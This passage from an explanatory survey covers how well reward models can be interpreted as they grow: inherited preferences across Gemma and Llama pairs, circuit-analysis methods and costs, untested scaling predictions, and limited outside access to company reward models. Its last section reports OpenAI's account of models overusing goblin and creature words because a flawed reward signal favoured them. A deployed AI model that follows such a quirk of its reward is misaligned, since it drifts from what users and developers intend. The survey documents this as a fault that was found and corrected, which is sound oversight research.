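### Does the inherited gap grow with size?

Christian and colleagues report that the difference between the two families increases with model size, but they measured this in language models, not trained reward models. Their method derives an implicit reward from two language models without training a reward model. It treats one model as the result of training the other on some reward. Under the usual reinforcement learning objective, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities then gives that reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

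The raw ratio gives absurd weight to words that neither model would ever use. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is 6.9. A real answer with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 gets only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiply by the average of the two probabilities:

$$s=\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability in the first model and $q$ is the probability in the second. The real answer now scores 0.35 and the nonsense token scores close to zero.

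They computed this score for all 21 pairs of a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion parameters) and a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion), using the question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, meaning that Llama favoured it by comparison. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B against the three sizes of Gemma:

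| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap | "Beauty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 | 0.11 |

"Beauty", in the last column, has no obvious connection with agency, yet its score more than tripled. That would happen if the larger Gemma models simply put more probability on "Love", leaving less for every other answer. The trend may therefore reflect a higher probability for the top answer as much as a growing difference in values, and it concerns only one question and two words. It is not known whether reward models trained from larger base models need more comparisons to lose an inherited preference. Christian and colleagues list scaling laws for size and data as future work.

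### More behaviours to test

Testing from the outside takes more computation as reward models get larger, but the increase is fairly modest. Each score takes one pass through the network, and the computation for a pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The number of inputs to cover is the bigger constraint. Christian and colleagues scored only 263 words from the values dictionary, but doing so on 54 questions with ten models required about 142,000 scores. Scoring the whole Llama vocabulary on those 54 questions would take about 7 million passes for a single model.

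Nobody has measured whether larger reward models have more separate biases. A larger network can distinguish more properties of a response, which could give it more biases or help it judge quality better. The results on released models fit either possibility.

### Circuit analysis in larger language models

Researchers have been explaining the parts of large networks for longer in ordinary language models than in reward models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined one narrow skill in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It studied how the model produces the right letter for a multiple-choice question whose answer it has learned.

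The researchers were able to run attribution and activation patching at that size, and used them to identify a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that produce the letter. They then examined the heads that select the correct letter. They could compress the information these heads use considerably without losing performance, and part of it seemed to represent an item's position in a list. But when they replaced the usual letters with random labels, this account only partly explained the heads' behaviour.

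More recent work studies the features of sparse autoencoders instead of heads. These features are easier to label but far more numerous. Two adjacent layers with 4,096 activations each have about 17 million possible links between them. If each layer instead has a dictionary of 65,536 features, there are 4.3 billion possible links, too many to test one at a time by intervention.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without interventions. It runs the network once on each input, records the activations, and fits a regression that predicts later features from earlier ones. A penalty on the regression weights removes most of the links between features, much as in the probes of AlphaZero. On a benchmark made up mostly of small artificial networks with known circuits, CircuitLasso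 was about as accurate as leading intervention methods and needed much less computation. Yin, Wei and colleagues applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The regression treats the relations between features as linear and finds which features vary together, so a link in its map is not evidence that changing one feature would change the other. Yin and colleagues present the result as a skeleton of the strongest dependencies. An auditor could use it to choose a few hundred links to test by patching, instead of testing billions.

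The best-known attempt from a leading company is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits of dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and a person could need several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. A reward model may score millions of responses during training, so at that rate people can explain only a few hand-picked cases.

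### Computing and labour costs

Running times for reward models come almost entirely from one library and one model size. Nadaf took half an hour to patch the 64 blocks of an 8-billion-parameter model for a single comparison. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 160 blocks, and each pass through it takes about nine times as much computation. If running time grows in proportion to both, one comparison would take about 11 hours. This estimate is probably too high, since 28 seconds per patch is slow for an 8-billion-parameter model and better code should reduce it. Memory is a firmer limit, because 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, and each of the processors Nadaf used holds only 80.

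The compute needed for gradient-based approximations grows more slowly with model size. These methods estimate the effect of every link from a few passes through the network, so adding blocks does not multiply the number of passes, though each pass still takes more compute in a larger model.

Building a dictionary of features takes a long time even for a model with 8 billion parameters. Nadaf puts the training time for one layer's sparse autoencoder at 8 to 24 hours on a single processor, or 11 to 32 days for all 32 layers. Labelling the features by hand would take longer. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 27 working weeks to label a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer. Language models therefore write the labels, and people check them.

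The table compares functions from across this history. It includes Chinchilla, a language model, because no published circuit study covers a reward model near its size.

| Function | Parameters | What people inspected | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's chess formula | 7 weights | Every term | Nothing about how it computes a score |
| KnightCap | 5,872 | Single weights as they changed during training | The combined effect of overlapping terms |
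| Stockfish's first neural network | About 10.5 million | The named inputs and the structure | What each of the 256 first-layer sums measures |
| GPT-J preference model | About 6 billion | Selected dictionary features in six layers | Part of each bias tested, and much of the deepest layer |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | Every block's direct contribution, with patching on a few comparisons | How the early layers shape the score |
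| Ten Gemma- and Llama-based reward models | 2–27 billion | Scores for value-laden words | How the network carries preferences over from its base model |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | The parts that choose an answer's letter | The same parts when the labels are random, and nearly every other skill |
| Reward models inside leading companies | Mostly unpublished | Nothing, by outsiders | Everything except what the developer discloses |

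Parameter count alone doesn't reliably show how much of a model a person can explain. The shogi function that Kaneko helped to tune has about four times as many weights as Stockfish's first network, but each weight still has a name. Losing those names hurt interpretability more than adding weights did. Size matters more once the names are gone, because someone then has to work out what each part means.

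Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. This concern is reasonable for reward models but untested, because no one has applied the same method for analyzing a model's internals to reward models of increasing size and recorded how much it explained in each.

### Predictions that nobody has tested

Nadaf proposes such a study, first on Skywork models of several sizes and then on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an open model from Nvidia with 340 billion parameters. Nadaf predicts that in larger models, the score gap between better and worse responses will emerge later in the network, attribution and patching will disagree more, and the directions for concepts such as verbosity will line up more closely with the reward head.

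Nadaf labels these as expectations and has not run the study, and no newer work appears to have tested them. Testing the prediction about attribution and patching would take a better experiment than the original, because the disagreement at 8 billion parameters may come largely from comparing responses of different lengths. If so, repeating the same comparison at three model sizes would reveal little about the effect of scale.

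### Closed reward models

Some large reward models are publicly available, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and the 70-billion-parameter gold model that Aouad and colleagues used. But Nemotron-4-340B-Reward needs about 680 gigabytes for its parameters alone, or nine processors of the kind that Nadaf used, before an auditor stores any activations. Many academic groups could afford to score some responses with it but not to patch it thoroughly.

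More money doesn't give outsiders access to the reward models inside the leading companies. Nadaf notes that tools that need the weights can't be used on these models. Outsiders can study the trained policies and try to infer the reward, as Beigi and colleagues did with *IR3*, but that method needs samples from the policy before and after reinforcement learning, and companies seldom release the earlier version.

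No developer appears to have published a systematic audit of a reward model it used in production. The nearest thing is OpenAI's post-mortem *Where the goblins came from*, which explains why some of its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often. The company traced this to a reward signal connected with a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal favoured creature words. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, then removed the signal from training and filtered examples containing those words out of the data.

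This is useful evidence that a developer can find and correct a specific fault in a production reward. But the search began with an odd habit in a released model, so it provides little evidence about faults with less obvious symptoms. The correction also came late for the next model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.
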